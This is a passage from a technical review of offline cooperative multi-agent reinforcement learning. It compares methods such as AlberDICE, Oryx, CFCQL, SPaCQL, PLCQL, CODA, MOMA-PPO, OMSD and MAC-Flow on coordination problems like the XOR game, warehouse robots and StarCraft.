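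The order in which the agents update could also affect the outcome. In the XOR game it determines which agent plays B, though both outcomes are equally good. Liu and colleagues compared a random order, a fixed order and a rule that favours agents with a larger expected gain on eight StarCraft datasets. The share of battles won differed by at most 0.06 between the orders on any dataset, and no order was best on all of them. The order may matter more in tasks where the roles in a convention are unequal.

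Training takes longer because each agent's update has to wait for the one before it. In the warehouse, AlberDICE needed 5 hours for two robots, 14 for four and 29 for six, so tripling the team multiplied the time by almost six. On the StarCraft map 6h_vs_8z, InSPO took 2.25 hours and CFCQL 0.75, but on 3s_vs_5z, with only three agents, they took 1.2 hours and 1 hour. Liu and colleagues cite a proposal to update small groups of agents one after another, with the agents in each group updated together. Agents within a group can then come into conflict again.

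### Letting the agents see one another's choices

AlberDICE and InSPO take turns only during training. When the robots are at work, each still chooses alone. An autoregressive policy extends the turn-taking to execution, so that each agent chooses after learning what the agents before it have chosen:

$$\pi(\boldsymbol{a} \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_j\big(a_j \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}\big)$$

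Here $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ is the history of all agents' observations and actions. Such a policy can represent any joint distribution. For example, it can exactly reproduce the joint closed form for the XOR game at $\alpha = 1$, which no factorised policy can. Agent 1 plays B 42% of the time, and agent 2 then always plays A. When agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays B 73% of the time. The team never plays (B,B) and doesn't have to commit to one convention.

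*Oryx* (Formanek, Mahjoub et al., 2025) combines this kind of policy with ICQ. Its network takes in all agents' observations over several timesteps and outputs action probabilities and values for each agent in turn. Training imitates the recorded actions with weights $\exp(A/\alpha)$. The advantage $A$ sums over agents how much better each agent's recorded action was than its average choice, given the actions of the agents before it. Since the logarithm of the joint policy is a sum of conditional terms, imitating the weighted joint actions no longer loses the dependence between the agents' actions.

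Oryx uses separate regularisation strengths for values and policy. The strength in the value targets is at least 1,000. Returns in StarCraft do not exceed 20, so there this changes the weights of recorded next actions by at most about 2%. The learned values are therefore almost those of the recorded behaviour, which limits how far errors can build up through bootstrapping. Nearly all the improvement comes from the policy step, where the strength is between 0.1 and 0.9 in StarCraft.

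The T-Maze task isolates what agents gain by knowing the actions chosen before theirs. Two agents each pick one of two colours without seeing anything, then must remember their choice as they walk to the goal of that colour, one at each end of the corridor. They lose the episode if both pick the same colour. Oryx scored 0.99 on data from a whole training run and 0.94 on expert data, out of a possible 1. With a constant in place of the earlier agents' actions, it scored 0.0 on both. The colour choice alone can't explain the whole drop, because two agents choosing at random would still differ half the time. Without the earlier agents' actions, the agents presumably also got in each other's way in the maze. ICQ also scored 0, with and without value decomposition.

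For larger teams, Formanek and colleagues used Connector, a grid on which each agent has to reach its own target and leaves a trail that blocks the others. With few agents, Oryx and ICQ performed similarly. At 23 agents, Oryx came close to the online team that produced the data, while ICQ reached about a quarter of its score. Oryx kept a clear lead up to 50 agents, though the 40- and 50-agent results come from only three training runs. The experiment includes neither AlberDICE nor InSPO, so it doesn't separate the benefit of seeing earlier actions from the benefit of sequential training.

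The warehouse allows a comparison with AlberDICE on the same data. The table gives average returns for two layouts, tiny and small. The small layout has more narrow passages.

| Method | Tiny, 2 robots | Tiny, 4 | Tiny, 6 | Small, 2 robots | Small, 4 | Small, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate imitation | 8.80 | 11.12 | 14.06 | 5.54 | 7.88 | 8.90 |
| OMAR | 6.77 | 14.39 | 16.13 | 4.40 | 7.12 | 8.41 |
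| AlberDICE | 11.15 | 13.11 | 15.72 | 5.97 | 8.18 | 9.65 |
| Oryx | 13.23 | 16.71 | 18.64 | 6.95 | 9.86 | 10.13 |

AlberDICE beat OMAR wherever passages were narrow, but OMAR was slightly ahead with four or six robots in the more open layout. Oryx was best in every column.

That lead comes from an unequal comparison, because Oryx's robots share their observations and choices, while AlberDICE's robots each act on their own 3 × 3 view of the floor. The data also favour Oryx, because Matsunaga and colleagues recorded them with an autoregressive team, whose robots could coordinate in ways that robots acting separately cannot copy.

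*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Oryx, presents the autoregressive form as an efficient way to represent centralised control. This form avoids a table of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents, but the agents still depend on communication at every step. If each agent takes 10 milliseconds to choose its action and send it on, the last of 50 agents waits about half a second before it can act, and a lost message leaves every later agent without an input it was trained on.

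Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, in *Cooperative Policy Agreement*, object that this contradicts decentralised execution and propose a way to restore it. They train an autoregressive team with a version of ICQ, then use it as a teacher for individual policies. These policies all take the same extra input, a key that the agents set in advance, for example from a common random seed or the time on their clocks. In the XOR game, the key works like a coin flip that both agents can see. On heads agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, and on tails they swap, so the team can use both conventions without sending a message. The key determines which convention the agents follow, but it carries no information about what another agent sees. In their derivation, every agent also knows the full state and uses it to work out the list of joint actions that the key selects from. Robots with different partial views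 could work out different lists and, even with the same key, follow different conventions.

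## When one agent's action changes, which actions should stand in for the others?

A team value function takes every agent's action as input, so to improve agent 1, the learner must try a new action for it and also choose actions for the others. It can take these from the others' current policies, which is how the team would really behave, but then several agents depart from the data at once and the joint action is probably OOD. It can instead keep the others' actions from the record it is training on. The joint action then differs from the recorded one only in agent 1's action, but the teammates may no longer act as they did in the data.

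AlberDICE and InSPO resample the records to favour those that fit the teammates' new policies. Other methods choose the teammates' actions differently, and must do so in both policy improvement and the targets of policy evaluation, because each needs a complete joint action.

### Best response under data

Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, call the use of recorded teammates best response under data. For a policy $\pi_i(s)$ that picks a single action, agent $i$'s update is

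$$\max_{\pi_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,\boldsymbol{a}) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[ Q\big(s, \pi_i(s), \boldsymbol{a}_{-i}\big) \right]$$

MADDPG, an online algorithm that trains one value function over joint actions, uses this update, and so do many offline methods.

Tilbury and colleagues isolated the effect of the update by studying games in which agents $x$ and $y$ each choose a number, and the reward is a polynomial of those numbers. The learner knows the reward function exactly, so there is no extrapolation error.

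In a simple two-agent game with reward $a_x a_y$, the agents do well if their actions have the same sign. If the team currently plays $(\theta_x, \theta_y)$, the reward rises fastest in the direction $(\theta_y, \theta_x)$, so each agent should raise its action if its partner's current action is positive and lower it if negative. Best response under data replaces the partner's current action with its average recorded one, which gives the direction $(\bar a_y, \bar a_x)$ whatever the team currently plays.

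Tilbury and colleagues sampled a dataset of actions uniformly from −1 to 1. By chance, agent $x$'s recorded actions averaged −0.02 and agent $y$'s averaged 0.04. Agent $x$ therefore always raises its number and agent $y$ always lowers its own. A team that starts at (0.5, 0.5) earns 0.25 and could earn more by raising both numbers, but it drifts until agent $y$'s number and the reward turn negative. Collecting more data of this kind doesn't help, because when actions are spread evenly around zero, the two averages have opposite signs half the time, whatever the size of the dataset.

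The same update is much less harmful online. When MADDPG kept only its most recent experience, the team took the best route to a high reward. With a larger store of old experience, the team took a less direct route but still reached the high reward, because MADDPG kept collecting new records of the partner's current actions.

The damage from the update depends on how the agents' actions interact. If the reward is $a_x + a_y$, the partner's action doesn't change an agent's best action, so the update does no damage. If it is $-(a_x - a_y)^2$, each agent settles on its partner's average recorded action, so the team reaches the best reward only if the two averages are equal.

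The hardest of the games, "twin peaks", has the reward

$$R(a_x, a_y) = -(a_x^2 + a_y^2) - 4a_x^2 a_y^2 + 5a_x a_y$$

in the version that the researchers plotted. Its two peaks are at (0.61, 0.61) and (−0.61, −0.61), with a reward of 0.56. Averaging agent $x$'s slope over the recorded $a_y$ and setting it to zero shows where its action settles:

$$\theta_x = \frac{5\,\bar a_y}{2 + 8\left(\bar a_y^2 + \sigma_y^2\right)}$$

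Here $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of agent $y$'s recorded actions. It appears because the average of $a_y^2$ is $\bar a_y^2 + \sigma_y^2$. If the data for both agents centre exactly on the best action, 0.61, the formula gives:

| Standard deviation of the recorded actions | Action each agent settles on | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
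| 1 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The term $-4a_x^2 a_y^2$ penalises large actions, so an agent with an erratic partner does best to choose a small action. The agent keeps responding to the partner's erratic recorded actions even though the partner no longer behaves that way. If the data centre on zero, both agents end at zero and earn no reward, however large or varied the dataset. With these coefficients and equally distributed actions for both agents, the update finds the peak at 0.61 only if the recorded mean lies between 0.41 and 0.61 and the standard deviation has one particular value for that mean, which is never above 0.10.

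More varied data reduce extrapolation error, but here they make the outcome worse, so keeping joint actions close to the dataset cannot be the only aim.

### Sampling records that resemble the current team

Tilbury and colleagues' remedy is to keep the update and change which records it uses. Their method, proximal joint-action prioritisation, draws each record with a priority of

$$\max\left( e^{-\eta d^2},\; \epsilon \right)$$

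where $d$ is the distance between the recorded joint action and the one the team would now choose, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the priority falls with distance. The minimum $\epsilon$ ensures that the learner still occasionally sees distant records. In the twin peaks game, with data centred on the peak, MADDPG with these priorities found the best action at every level of spread that they tried.

The improvement depends on how sharply the priorities fall with distance. Suppose the recorded actions follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the priority is $e^{-10 d^2}$, where $d$ is the Euclidean distance, with no minimum priority. The agents then settle on 0.58 instead of 0.44 and earn 0.56.

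This precision reduces the amount of usable data. The weighted sample is about as informative as 31% of the records. For eight agents with the same spread of actions, the figure would be 0.9%, because a record must match all of them to get a high weight. If no record is close to the current policy, every record gets the minimum priority, and the method reduces to ordinary best response under data.

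The researchers also tested the method on a HalfCheetah robot with two agents, adding it to a version of MADDPG with a conservative penalty. They measured distance as the average difference between recorded and current actions over a whole trajectory and all agents. Averaging limits the loss of data, but a large mismatch by one agent at one moment may change the average little. They report that prioritising reduced the distance and improved performance, but show the scores only as plots. They acknowledge that a good distance measure is hard to find when actions have many dimensions.

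### CFCQL penalises one agent's departure at a time

Prioritising changes the records, whereas CFCQL changes the value function. Shao and colleagues start from conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions that the policy favours and raises those of recorded ones. They apply it to a value function for the whole team, but lower the values of joint actions in which only one agent departs from the data. To the usual training error they add

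$$c\left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, \mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i,\; \boldsymbol{a}_{-i} \sim \mu}\left[ Q(s, a_i, \boldsymbol{a}_{-i}) \right] - \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{a} \sim \mu}\left[ Q(s, \boldsymbol{a}) \right] \right)$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1 and can be equal or larger for agents that have moved further from their data. On one StarCraft map, moderately favouring those agents usually worked best, but the setting made little difference.

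In the earlier example of eight agents, a penalty on the joint action lowers its value by $255c$, while the CFCQL penalty lowers it by only $c$. The CFCQL penalty averages over the agents, so it does not grow with team size.

Shao and colleagues turn this into a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Suppose that each agent takes every action with a probability of at least $\epsilon$ in the data. Apart from a sampling error, the shortfall is at most

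$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon} - 1\right) \;\text{ for CFCQL}, \qquad \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^n} - 1\right) \;\text{ for the penalty on the joint action}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and eight agents, the terms in brackets are 9 and 99,999,999. The second is too large to give a useful guarantee, but the method doesn't necessarily do that badly in practice. The analysis also assumes the behaviour policy is a product of individual policies, so it doesn't cover data from a team whose agents coordinated.

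The experiments also favour CFCQL over the joint penalty. In Equal Line, a task where agents have to spread out evenly along a line, the joint penalty did much worse as the team grew, while CFCQL stayed about level with the recorded expert team. On average over 16 StarCraft datasets, CFCQL won 54% of battles, plain imitation 38% and the joint penalty 19%. Team size doesn't fully explain the joint penalty's low scores, because it won 39% of battles on the map 2s3z and only 5% on 5m_vs_6m, and both maps have five agents.

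For continuous actions, CFCQL also takes the other agents' actions from the dataset when it improves one agent's policy. Shao and colleagues found this critical on HalfCheetah, where it did better than taking all agents' actions from their current policies. They explain that the penalty trains the values of joint actions in which one agent's action is new, but not of those in which every agent's action is new. Using recorded actions keeps the policy from exploiting untrained values, but each agent is again learning to respond to outdated teammates. CFCQL could therefore fail as in the polynomial games, even with accurate values.

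When CFCQL evaluates a policy, its targets still use every agent's new action in the next state, and its penalty does not directly cover such joint actions.

The XOR game tests the penalty on data from agents that coordinated. In the dataset with three joint actions, (B,B) differs from a recorded joint action in only one agent's action, so the penalty lowers its value. CFCQL's poor score in this game therefore probably comes from QMIX, which it uses for discrete actions. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that CFCQL inherits the IGM condition and cannot solve tasks that violate it.

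### Replacing only some of the next actions

Jin and Montana apply the same idea to the targets. Partial action replacement starts from the recorded next joint action, picks $k$ agents at random and gives them new actions from their current policies. The other $n-k$ agents keep their recorded actions. The target becomes

$$r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[ Q\big(s', \boldsymbol{a}'^{(k)}\big) \right]$$

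where $\boldsymbol{a}'^{(k)}$ is the partly replaced joint action. With $k = n$ this is the usual target, and with $k = 1$ it stays as close to the data as it can while still reflecting a change in the policy.

A small $k$ makes the value estimates more reliable, but it also makes the learner miss improvements that need several agents to change together. Suppose robot 1 always goes first in the aisle, but the team would do better if robot 2 went first. If only robot 1 changes its action, both robots wait, and if only robot 2 changes, they meet in the middle, so each change looks bad on its own.

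Jin and Montana compared CFCQL with a version that always replaces one agent's action:

| Task and data | CFCQL, all replaced | One replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, random | 62.2 | 77.7 |
| Cooperative navigation, medium-replay | 52.2 | 58.2 |
| Cooperative navigation, medium | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| Cooperative navigation, expert | 112.0 | 97.2 |
| World, random | 68.0 | 89.9 |
| World, medium-replay | 73.4 | 82.5 |
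| World, medium | 93.8 | 88.6 |
| World, expert | 119.7 | 106.5 |

Replacing one action was better on the random and medium-replay data, and worse on the medium and expert data. This is roughly what we would expect if agents act independently in the weaker data and coordinate in the better data. When agents coordinate tightly, changing even one agent's action can make the joint action out-of-distribution.

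Their main method, soft partial conservative Q-learning (SPaCQL), therefore mixes all values of $k$. It trains ten value networks and uses the standard deviation of their estimates, $u_k$, as a measure of uncertainty. The target uses the lowest estimate for each $k$ and combines them with weights

$$w_k = \frac{1/u_k}{\sum_{j} 1/u_j}$$

If the standard deviations for replacing the actions of one, two and three agents are 0.5, 1 and 2, the weights are 57%, 29% and 14%, and the target replaces the actions of 1.6 agents on average. SPaCQL also keeps CFCQL's penalty.

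The analysis assumes that the recorded agents acted independently. The error in the estimated value of the policy then has a term for distribution shift of at most

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sum_{i} \mathrm{TV}(\pi_i, \mu_i)$$

where TV is the total variation distance between an agent's new and recorded behaviour. For SPaCQL, the average number of replaced agents, multiplied by the average distance per agent, takes the place of the sum. The term is linear in the number of agents that change, but the constant is very large. At a discount factor of 0.99 it is 39,600. Rewards in the analysis lie between −1 and 1, so no value can be wrong by more than 200, and the bound says something only if the distances add up to less than about 0.005.

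For agents that coordinated, Jin and Montana add to the sum a number $\kappa$, which is the largest total variation distance between the recorded joint behaviour and the product of the individual behaviours. $\kappa$ can never exceed 1, but it can grow with the team, although they describe it as a constant that does not depend on team size. For the two equally common conventions that Qiao and colleagues describe, it is 0.5 with two agents and 0.99 with eight.

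SPaCQL had the highest score on 10 of 16 datasets from three particle tasks and HalfCheetah. These included all the random and medium-replay datasets, where it gave the most weight to replacing one agent. It did not have the highest score on any of the four expert datasets, although it shifted weight there towards replacing two or three agents.

Partial replacement makes SPaCQL's values more reliable, but its policy improvement still follows best response under data, so each agent learns to fit the teammates in the dataset.

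### Learning how many actions to replace

SPaCQL evaluates $n$ different targets at every update. PLCQL, a 2026 follow-up by Jin and Montana, instead trains a small network that uses the next state to choose one value of $k$, the number of agents whose actions are replaced. It treats this choice as a contextual bandit problem, in which each choice brings an immediate reward and doesn't affect later situations. The reward is the estimated value of the resulting joint action, multiplied by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.5 as the value networks' estimates diverge. The error bound has the same form as SPaCQL's, with the expected value of $k$ in place of the average number of replaced agents.

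This reward has two weaknesses. First, it favours the $k$ with the highest estimated value, which is often an overestimate. The discount for disagreement is at most a half, so an estimate more than double the true value can still get the highest reward. Second, when values are negative, the discount raises the reward instead of lowering it. A joint action worth −10 has a reward of −10 if the networks agree and close to −5 if they disagree strongly, so the network would learn to prefer uncertain choices.

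PLCQL still scored highest on 21 of 32 datasets and beat SPaCQL on 27. The table gives simple averages of the published scores over the 12 particle datasets and 16 StarCraft datasets that the methods share.

| Method | Agents with new actions in the target | Particle tasks, average score | StarCraft, battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the joint action | All | 40.8 | 19% |
| CFCQL | All | 81.9 | 54% |
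| SPaCQL | Weighted mixture | 90.7 | 55% |
| PLCQL | Chosen for each state | 98.4 | 60% |

On the same particle datasets, Kim and Sycara's retuned per-agent TD3+BC scored 89.7, almost as much as SPaCQL, although they chose its imitation weight separately for each task.

StarCraft win rates differed widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. On the mixed data for 3s_vs_5z, PLCQL won 47% of battles with a standard deviation of 49 points over five runs, so some runs must have won nearly every battle and others almost none. CFCQL won 60% on the same data, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

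An ablation on cooperative navigation with medium-replay data seems to show that choosing $k$ for each state matters a great deal. PLCQL scored 95.4, compared with 58.2 when it always replaced one agent's action and 52.2 when it replaced all of them. Without the discount for disagreement it scored 90.6. But the result for replacing all actions is identical to CFCQL's published result, including the standard deviation, and the two also match on the ablation's StarCraft dataset. If Jin and Montana reused CFCQL's results instead of rerunning the variant, part of the gain may come from PLCQL's ten value networks, which CFCQL lacks. SPaCQL, which also has ten, scored 71.9.

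PLCQL chooses how many agents to replace but picks which ones at random. In a larger team where only two robots need to coordinate, it cannot single out that pair. Its policy improvement step still uses best response under data.

### Generating the partners' current behaviour

A learner could avoid outdated partners by generating new records in which they behave as they do now. Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, train a diffusion model on the recorded trajectories of the whole team and then steer it towards the current policy. The aim is to sample a trajectory $\tau$ with probability

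$$\tilde p(\tau) \;\propto\; p_{\mathcal{D}}(\tau)\, \exp\Big( g \sum_t \log \pi(\boldsymbol{a}_t \mid \boldsymbol{o}_t) \Big)$$

Here $p_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the distribution of recorded trajectories and $g$ sets the steering strength. At $g = 1$, a trajectory's weight is the probability that the current team would choose its actions. Exact reweighting would also divide by the probability of those actions under the behaviour policy, but that policy is unknown, and dividing by tiny probabilities makes the weights unstable. Without this division, the samples favour behaviour that is common in the data.

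Suppose that in the XOR game with three recorded joint actions, agent 1 now plays B 90% of the time and agent 2 plays B 10% of the time. The generated records never include (B,B), and at $g = 1$, 89% of them are (B,A), so agent 2 learns from a partner who behaves much like the real agent 1.

The same restriction causes trouble if the team's policy has already moved outside the recorded joint behaviour. If both agents play B 90% of the time, they play (B,B) in 81% of games. The generated records still cannot contain (B,B), and about 95% of them are split equally between (A,B) and (B,A). Agent 1 then sees a partner who plays A about half the time, although its real partner does so only 10% of the time. The method removes outdated partner actions only while the current policy stays within the recorded joint behaviour.

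Hedman and colleagues tested CODA with MADDPG on the polynomial games, with actions between −1 and 1. They compared it with MADDPG trained on the original data, on data from the diffusion model without steering, and on generated data that favoured high values. In the product game, the high-value data also led to the best reward, but only because agent $y$ reached the limit of its range and the team then moved along the edge to a good corner. In the twin peaks game, where no edge leads to the optimum, CODA reached a peak while all three alternatives ended at (0, 0). High-value data do not solve the problem because they stay the same while the policy changes.

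Policies in these games consist of two numbers, which the diffusion model can take as an input. For a neural network policy, CODA instead nudges the generated actions towards the policy's choices at each denoising step. On a two-agent HalfCheetah, stronger nudging made the generated trajectories more likely under the current policy up to a point, beyond which the likelihood fell sharply. CODA nudges only the actions, so the model has to adjust the generated states and rewards to match, and these may not obey the real physics.

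There is little evidence that this improves performance in larger tasks. On HalfCheetah, the published paper tests only the steering. An April 2026 preprint of *CODA* also reported returns over 16 training runs. The gains were largest on the replay and good datasets, but on the good data the averages for all three variants were within 0.3% of each other (7,186 to 7,208). On medium and poor data, CODA did no better than the diffusion model without steering. The preprint suggests this is because an improving policy moves beyond the behaviour in these datasets.

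### Practising in a learned model

Model-based methods learn a model of the environment from the dataset, then train the team in that model. Each agent trains alongside its teammates' current policies, so one agent's change affects what the others experience, as it would online. Agents need this feedback for strategy agreement, which means settling on one of several good conventions.

Barde and colleagues use this approach in MOMA-PPO, which trains the team in the model with a standard online algorithm. In a repeated coordination game with favourable, neutral and unfavourable datasets, it was the only method with decentralised execution to solve the game on all three. MOMA-PPO's agents also coordinated on a two-agent robot arm with data from several incompatible experts, where methods that train each agent independently failed. On a four-agent Ant, MOMA-PPO clearly outperformed the model-free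 methods. However, the robot results come from only three training runs.

Practising in a model solves the problem of outdated partners but not that of OOD joint actions. In the XOR game with three recorded joint actions, the model must predict the reward for the unrecorded one, (B,B). If it adds up the effects of the two agents' actions, it predicts a reward of 2, and a team practising in it will learn to play (B,B). MOMA-PPO lowers the reward where the model is uncertain. Researchers usually estimate this uncertainty from the disagreement between several models, which doesn't help if they all make the same wrong prediction.

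Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, relate the model's errors to the team's performance. Their method infers a hidden state from all agents' past observations and actions, which makes it usable when nobody recorded the full state. It then trains several models that predict the next state, the reward and each agent's observation. Let $I$ be the average KL divergence between the real environment's outcomes and the models' predictions on the recorded data. The shortfall from the best policy is at most

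$$2\mathcal{R}_{\max} \sqrt{1 - \exp\left( -\frac{C\, I}{1-\gamma} \right)}$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\max}$ limits the size of the returns. The coefficient $C$ limits how much more often the learned and optimal policies visit any combination of state and joint action than the dataset does.

With an error of $I = 0.001$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is $0.62\mathcal{R}_{\max}$ for $C = 1$ and $1.59\mathcal{R}_{\max}$ for $C = 10$. If the policy visits a joint action that the behaviour policy never takes, $C$ is infinite and the bound is $2\mathcal{R}_{\max}$, which is uninformative. More data make $I$ smaller, but the bound shrinks only if the data cover the joint actions that the policies use. Since $I$ is an average over recorded joint actions, it can be close to zero while the model is badly wrong about (B,B).

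Xiong and colleagues tested the method on 12 single-robot datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, dividing control of each robot among several agents with partial views. It scored highest on eight datasets and second highest on the other four. Average scores were 36.5 for their method, 25.8 for MOMA-PPO, 25.5 for imitation and 12.6 for OMAR. MOMA-PPO was barely better than imitation, although the partial views may have put it at a disadvantage.

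Imitation outscored every other method on the expert data for two of the three robots, with 106.0 to 85.4 on Walker2d. On the random Hopper data, the new method scored 31.2 and imitation 3.2. In these tests, training in a model helped most where the data were varied but poor, and it hurt performance on some datasets where imitation already worked.

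## Can a generative model of joint behaviour supply the constraint?

To keep a team's joint actions within the data, a learner needs a model of the recorded joint behaviour, $\mu(\boldsymbol{a} \mid s)$. If the actions are discrete, a network can predict them one agent at a time, as AlberDICE's does. For continuous actions, the usual choice is a Gaussian, which has a single peak and so cannot represent two different ways of cooperating, though diffusion and flow models can. CODA uses a diffusion model to generate training data, but such a model can also constrain the policy directly.

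### One peak for two conventions

Qiao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two agents each choose a number between −1 and 1 and earn the product $a_1 a_2$. Half of the recorded joint actions scatter around (0.8, 0.8) and half around (−0.8, −0.8), with a spread of 0.3.

A single Gaussian fitted to these data peaks at (0, 0), halfway between the two conventions. If 0.3 is a standard deviation, the recorded actions are about 0.2% as dense there as at either convention. A KL penalty against this Gaussian therefore pulls the team towards a joint action that the data almost never contain and that earns nothing. Modelling the correlation between the agents' actions stretches the Gaussian along the diagonal but leaves its peak at (0, 0).

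Giving each agent a separate model with two peaks fails differently. In this continuous-action version of the XOR problem, the product of the two models has four peaks, and the team's reward is −0.64 at two of them, (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.8).

### Diffusion, flows and the score

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added in varying amounts to recorded actions. It generates an action by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at a time, often over dozens or hundreds of steps.

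The same network also provides the score, which is the gradient of the log-density:

$$\nabla_{\boldsymbol{a}} \log \mu(\boldsymbol{a} \mid s) \approx -\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\sigma}$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $\sigma$ is a low noise level. The score points in the direction where the density of recorded actions rises fastest. A learner can use it to push a policy towards the data without generating any actions.

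Flow matching is similar to diffusion but simpler. It draws a noise vector $\boldsymbol{x}_0$ and a recorded action $\boldsymbol{x}_1$, connects them with a straight line, and trains a network to predict the velocity $\boldsymbol{x}_1 - \boldsymbol{x}_0$ at random points along the line. To generate an action, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity. In the product game, the model moves noise with $a_1 + a_2 > 0$ to one convention and the rest to the other, so few samples land between them.

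### OMSD: each agent follows the data given the agents before it

Qiao and colleagues' method, OMSD, applies the chain rule of probability to the behaviour policy:

$$\mu(\boldsymbol{a} \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mu_i\big(a_i \mid s, a_{<i}\big)$$

where $a_{<i}$ stands for the actions of agents 1 to $i-1$. Any joint distribution splits in this way, so the recorded agents need not have acted independently. Autoregressive policies use the same rule for the learned policy, but OMSD uses it only for the model of the data and keeps the learned policy factorised.

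The training has three stages:

1. Implicit Q-learning estimates one value function over all agents' actions, so OMSD does not need the IGM condition.
2. Each agent gets its own diffusion model, which takes the earlier agents' actions as an extra input. These models can train in parallel.
3. The agents update their policies in turn, and agent $i$ follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[ \Big( \nabla_{a_i} Q(s,\boldsymbol{a}) + \alpha\, \nabla_{a_i} \log \mu_i\big(a_i \mid s, a_{<i}\big) \Big)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \pi_{\theta_i}(s) \Big]$$

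where $\theta_i$ are the parameters of agent $i$'s policy and $a_{<i}$ are the actions that the earlier agents' updated policies now choose. (Qiao and colleagues write $1/\beta$ for $\alpha$.)

Suppose that in the product game agent 1 currently plays 0.5 and agent 2 plays −0.4. A model of agent 2's actions alone gives a score of −4.4, which pushes agent 2 towards −0.8 and the team towards (0.8, −0.8). Conditioning on agent 1's action of 0.5 changes the score to +10.8, which pushes agent 2 towards 0.8, where the two agents agree.

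Agent 2 doesn't see agent 1's action at execution, but it doesn't need to, because OMSD's policies are deterministic. Agent 1's action in a given state is fixed, so agent 2 can learn the matching action in advance. This reasoning is weaker when agents observe different things, because agent 2 cannot always tell what agent 1 has observed. Qiao and colleagues note that every agent receives the full state in the MuJoCo data that Wang and colleagues recorded.

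OMSD also simplifies the gradient. Agent 1's action appears in the conditional models of all later agents, so the gradient of an exact joint penalty would include terms that push agent 1 towards actions compatible with theirs. OMSD drops these terms, so agent 1 chooses a convention from its own data and the value function, and the others adapt to it. Qiao and colleagues tried three agent orders on a three-agent Hopper and found no significant difference, but they did not test the effect of order on data with known conflicting conventions.

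### OMSD's results

In the product game, OMSD and a learner that controls both agents always earned 1. Two variants that regularise each agent against its own records averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which suggests the agents' signs matched about half the time.

On nine datasets from the three particle tasks, OMSD averaged 126.7 and CFCQL, the next best method, averaged 87.3. OMSD scored highest on every dataset except the expert data for cooperative navigation. The comparison leaves out the medium-replay datasets, from which Qiao and colleagues could not learn a useful value function, possibly because they contain only 62,500 records instead of a million. Most of the baseline scores also come from earlier papers. On the random predator data, where OMSD scored 133.9, the comparison uses a TD3+BC score of 5.7, which Kim and Sycara raised to 105.0 by retuning.

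Qiao and colleagues also kept the chain of conditionals but replaced the diffusion models with simpler ones: Gaussian mixtures, which have several peaks, and a normalising flow, which reshapes one Gaussian through an invertible mapping. The table gives scores on the predator task.

| Data | Implicit Q-learning alone | Mixture of 4 Gaussians | Mixture of 8 Gaussians | Normalising flow | Diffusion |
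|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100.2 | 68.1 | 60.9 | 49.4 | 161.4 |
| Medium | 65.4 | 54.9 | 55.3 | 53.2 | 137.1 |
| Random | 53.6 | 88.6 | 86.4 | 114.8 | 133.9 |

On the expert and medium data, the simpler models did worse than the policy that implicit Q-learning had already produced. A correct decomposition is therefore not enough if the conditional models are inaccurate, because their scores push the agents in the wrong direction. Qiao and colleagues suspect that the normalising flow puts probability between the conventions because it cannot split one connected region into two.

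The regularisation strength $\alpha$ still needs tuning, and its best value ranged from 2 on random predator data to 1,000 on expert navigation data. Qiao and colleagues describe performance as stable over a broad range of $\alpha$, but the best values in their appendix differ greatly between tasks. OMSD has no version for discrete actions yet, and it was tested on teams of at most six agents.

### MAC-Flow: one joint model, many fast policies

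OMSD uses its generative models only as a source of gradients. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) introduces MAC-Flow, which instead trains the policies to copy a generative model's actions. MAC-Flow first trains a single flow model to imitate the whole team. This model takes all agents' observations $\boldsymbol{o}$ and a noise vector $\boldsymbol{z}$ and produces a joint action $\mu_\phi(\boldsymbol{o},\boldsymbol{z})$ in ten steps.

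Distillation then trains a small network for each agent to produce its part of that action in one step, from its own observation $o_i$ and its own part of the noise, $z_i$. The individual policies minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ -Q(\boldsymbol{o},\boldsymbol{a}) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| \pi_i(o_i, z_i) - [\mu_\phi(\boldsymbol{o},\boldsymbol{z})]_i \big\|^2 \right]$$

where $\boldsymbol{a}$ is the joint action of the individual policies and $[\,\cdot\,]_i$ picks out agent $i$'s part. This resembles TD3+BC with the flow model's action in place of the recorded one, so the target no longer has to be the average of several recorded actions. The team value is the average of individual values, which satisfies IGM. The targets in policy evaluation use next actions from the joint flow model, not from the individual policies, which keeps most OOD joint actions out of them.

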